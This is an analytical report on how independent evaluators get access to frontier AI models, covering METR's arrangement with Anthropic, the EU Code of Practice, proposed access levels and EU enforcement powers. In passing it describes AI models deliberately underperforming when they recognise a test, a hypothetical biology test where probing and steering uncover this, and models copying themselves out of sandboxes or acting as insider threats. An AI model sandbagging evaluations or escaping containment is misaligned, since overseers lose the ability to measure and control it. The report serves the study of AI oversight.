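Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

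Krell's objection is strongest for problems that leave few traces. Suppose Anthropic's teams produce 1,000 relevant documents a week and each of the six evaluators can read 40. Together they read 240, or 24%. If they choose at random and only one document mentions a problem, they have a 24% chance of seeing it. If ten documents mention it, the chance that they see at least one is

1 − 0.76<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.94, or 94%.

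A small team can therefore find a widespread problem quite reliably but may miss one that a few people have kept secret. Evaluators can improve their chances by asking employees where to look, which is another reason to protect those conversations.

Unlike bank examiners, who usually keep their reports confidential, METR can publish its findings, so the public may learn more about Anthropic than about most banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners, put its architecture off limits or end the inspection, because the examiners' powers come from the law. METR's access comes from an agreement that Anthropic made voluntarily.

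## The EU Code of Practice and other rules on evaluator access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give METR internal access, but both have also signed a European code, published on 10 July 2025, that commits them to outside testing. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool, drafted by independent experts, to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the other signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta didn't sign, but it still has to comply with the Act and can choose another way to do so.

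The promises to evaluators are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

### What evaluators should get

Before releasing such a model, a signatory must have independent outsiders test it for serious risks, which always include help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The signatory must provide "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Depending on the test, that can mean activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning, a version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and earlier test results. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests.

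Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these tests without the evaluator's express permission. The evaluator with 1,000 secret biology questions could cite this promise if a developer wanted to keep logs, although it couldn't check whether the developer had obeyed. The promise causes a problem in hacking tests, because a developer that can't look at the traffic can't help stop a model that breaks out. The evaluator could permit live monitoring on condition that the developer deletes the logs by an agreed date.

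After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of a model, its written reasoning and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They may store the results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but can't train on the tests without permission.

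Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse personal data, and may keep only the personal data they need. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless there is an exceptional reason, such as a finding that would help attackers.

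### When a developer can do without them

A signatory can skip outside testing before release if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must raise no materially different risks, score no more than trivially higher on short benchmarks, and have no known changes that make it more dangerous. The developer makes this comparison itself, so a model that underperforms when it recognises a test could be exempted from the outside testing that might have revealed the problem.

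The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable in a field with only a few dozen evaluators, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering terms so poor that good evaluators turn them down.

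To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in testing, "appropriate" information security and, if it needs confidential information, an agreement to protect that information. It can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The definition doesn't rule out payment, so a developer can still pay the evaluator it has chosen. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, later held a workshop on evaluator qualifications and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

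### The security it expects

The chapter is much more specific about the developer's security than the evaluator's. Developers have to plan for an outside group of about ten experienced hackers with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access. They must also plan for insider threats, which are defined to include AI models. The RUSI taskforce's matrix, published ten months later, had no row for AI models as insider threats.

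The listed controls include zero trust architecture, a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, limits on the rate of output, and sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. The list also includes secure enclaves, but only "as appropriate". Developers can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same aim.

Two of the controls affect evaluators directly. Contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights need background checks, and an evaluator's right to access doesn't override this requirement. Developers must also review, at least every six months, who can access the weights. That is too infrequent for a four-week test, because a forgotten permission could last another five months after the test ends before anyone reviewed it.

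"Appropriate" security could mean almost anything for an evaluator. METR had strong login protections and a certificate from an outside auditor when somebody stole its key in March 2026. A checklist of certificates would therefore be a poor test, and a developer should instead ask what someone could access with a stolen account.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. The means can be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The definition doesn't specify whether a biology test needs fine-tuning or a hacking test needs access to activations. Developers also have to consider the security risk of deeper access, so two companies could reach opposite answers in good faith. The industry uses similar wording. The Frontier Model Forum's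 *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

Charnock and colleagues tried to make the word more concrete. They distinguish between black-box, grey-box and white-box access, a distinction the RUSI taskforce borrowed, and also consider what the evaluator is told about the model and how much time the evaluator has. They combine all three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

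| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusals, filters on or off | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | Detailed settings, methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
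| AL3 | All activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for big jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result or when privacy tools make that level of access safe. They think companies could offer AL2 today. More of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. Even the full training data might not reveal a backdoor that would show up in the activations, and an evaluator with three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

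Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the glossary, with AL1 as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as "more innovative". They infer part of AL1 from the rules for released models, reasoning that if outsiders can use a version with few safeguards after release, letting them use it before release probably carries a similar security risk. The argument is good, but calling AL1 best practice makes the industry look better than it is, since outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had only a week.

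AL1 may also be too low a minimum. Under the chapter's opening principles, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues' proposed matching would often make this AL2. They accept that best practice isn't always enough and that people can read the Code differently.

The state of the art also changes. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire analyse its models' internals.

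### One biology test at three levels

Suppose a developer will add stronger safeguards if its new model can answer at least 60% of the evaluator's 1,000 biology questions. The model can answer 75% with the right methods, but nobody knows this yet.

With AL1, the evaluator uses the version without refusals and gets 55%. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the score is clearly below the threshold, and the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards. More questions of the same kind would only have increased confidence in the wrong result, because prompts alone don't bring out the model's full ability.

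With **AL2**, the evaluator fine-tunes a copy, which scores 68%. The developer now adds the safeguards. But the evaluator can't tell whether the first version was deliberately underperforming or how much the copy learned from the new examples.

With **AL3**, a probe of the activations suggests that the model recognised many of the questions as part of a test. When the evaluator steers the model to suppress this recognition, the score rises to 75%. The breakdown of the training data shows how much similar laboratory material the model had seen. The evaluator would still miss weaknesses it hadn't thought to look for, and wouldn't learn whether a beginner could follow the answers in a real laboratory.

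In this example AL2 is enough for the right decision, and the extra access in AL3 changes only the explanation. That supports least privilege, but the developer couldn't have known beforehand that AL2 would be enough. A sensible contract would start at AL2 and let the evaluator ask for more access if the results were close to the threshold or hard to explain.

### The regulator's own access

Until August 2026 the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos.

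The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August. Article 91 lets it request documents and information from developers. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The panel has 60 members, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and companies that refuse face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on 10 August, sets detailed rules on the means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information.

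These powers go further than METR's agreement with Anthropic in at least one way. Model architecture is off limits to METR, but signatories of the Code have to keep a detailed description of it that the AI Office can request.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which conflicts with Borak's earlier report. It adds that one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another covered copyright and training data.

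In November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December there was no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation, and three civil society groups were still urging the EU in an open letter to start one. The delay fits the Commission's description of technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

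The AI Office is also still building the capacity to run tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was working on its own secure test environments. The AI Office was adding 38 people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Code's drafting chairs had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone. The office has sought advice on embedded evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

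According to Dataconomy's summary, Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they learn confidential, especially trade secrets, intellectual property and source code. The Commission can therefore see things that METR can't, but METR may be able to tell the public more. Secrets could also leak from the Commission. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would secure access to a frontier model, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

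### An audit duty and a voluntary standard

An Illinois law from July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A yearly audit of a company could catch bad practices that a test of one model would miss, though it might come months after a dangerous release. Its usefulness also depends heavily on what the auditor has a right to see. If a company could withhold a file and the audit report didn't mention it, readers wouldn't know that the audit was incomplete.

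AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. It requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing (quoted in Charnock et al.). The standard also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses where they matter to the test, and allowing fine-tuning if users will be able to fine-tune the model. "Sufficient" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", but tying it to the particular test makes it clearer. An evaluator that claims only to have measured how a public chatbot answers questions needs less access than one that claims to have found the limit of a model's abilities.

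AEF-1 is voluntary, so an evaluator can't use it to force a developer to grant access. The evaluator can decline the job or, as SecureBio does, state in its report that its access was insufficient.

### Who can refuse, and who finds out

| Rule | Who decides what the evaluator can't see | Who learns of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Code, before release | The developer, though the AI Office can question the decision | The AI Office learns what access the evaluator had; the public may get only a summary |
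| Code, after release | The developer, using criteria it has published | No specific duty to report refusals |
| Article 92 | The Commission, which can fine a developer for refusing | The Commission, directly |
| AEF-1 | The developer | Readers, if the evaluator reports it |

Illinois isn't in the table because an annual duty doesn't by itself settle either question.

Under the Code, each developer sends the AI Office a report on its model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report has to justify any decision not to use outside evaluators and describe the access given to any who were used. It doesn't have to list access they requested but didn't get, so an evaluator's access could look adequate even if it asked to fine-tune the model and was only allowed to query it.

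The chapter allows the evaluator to describe its access directly to the AI Office, which is a better arrangement. Developers should make this their normal practice and let evaluators publish the same description, including any requests the developer refused.
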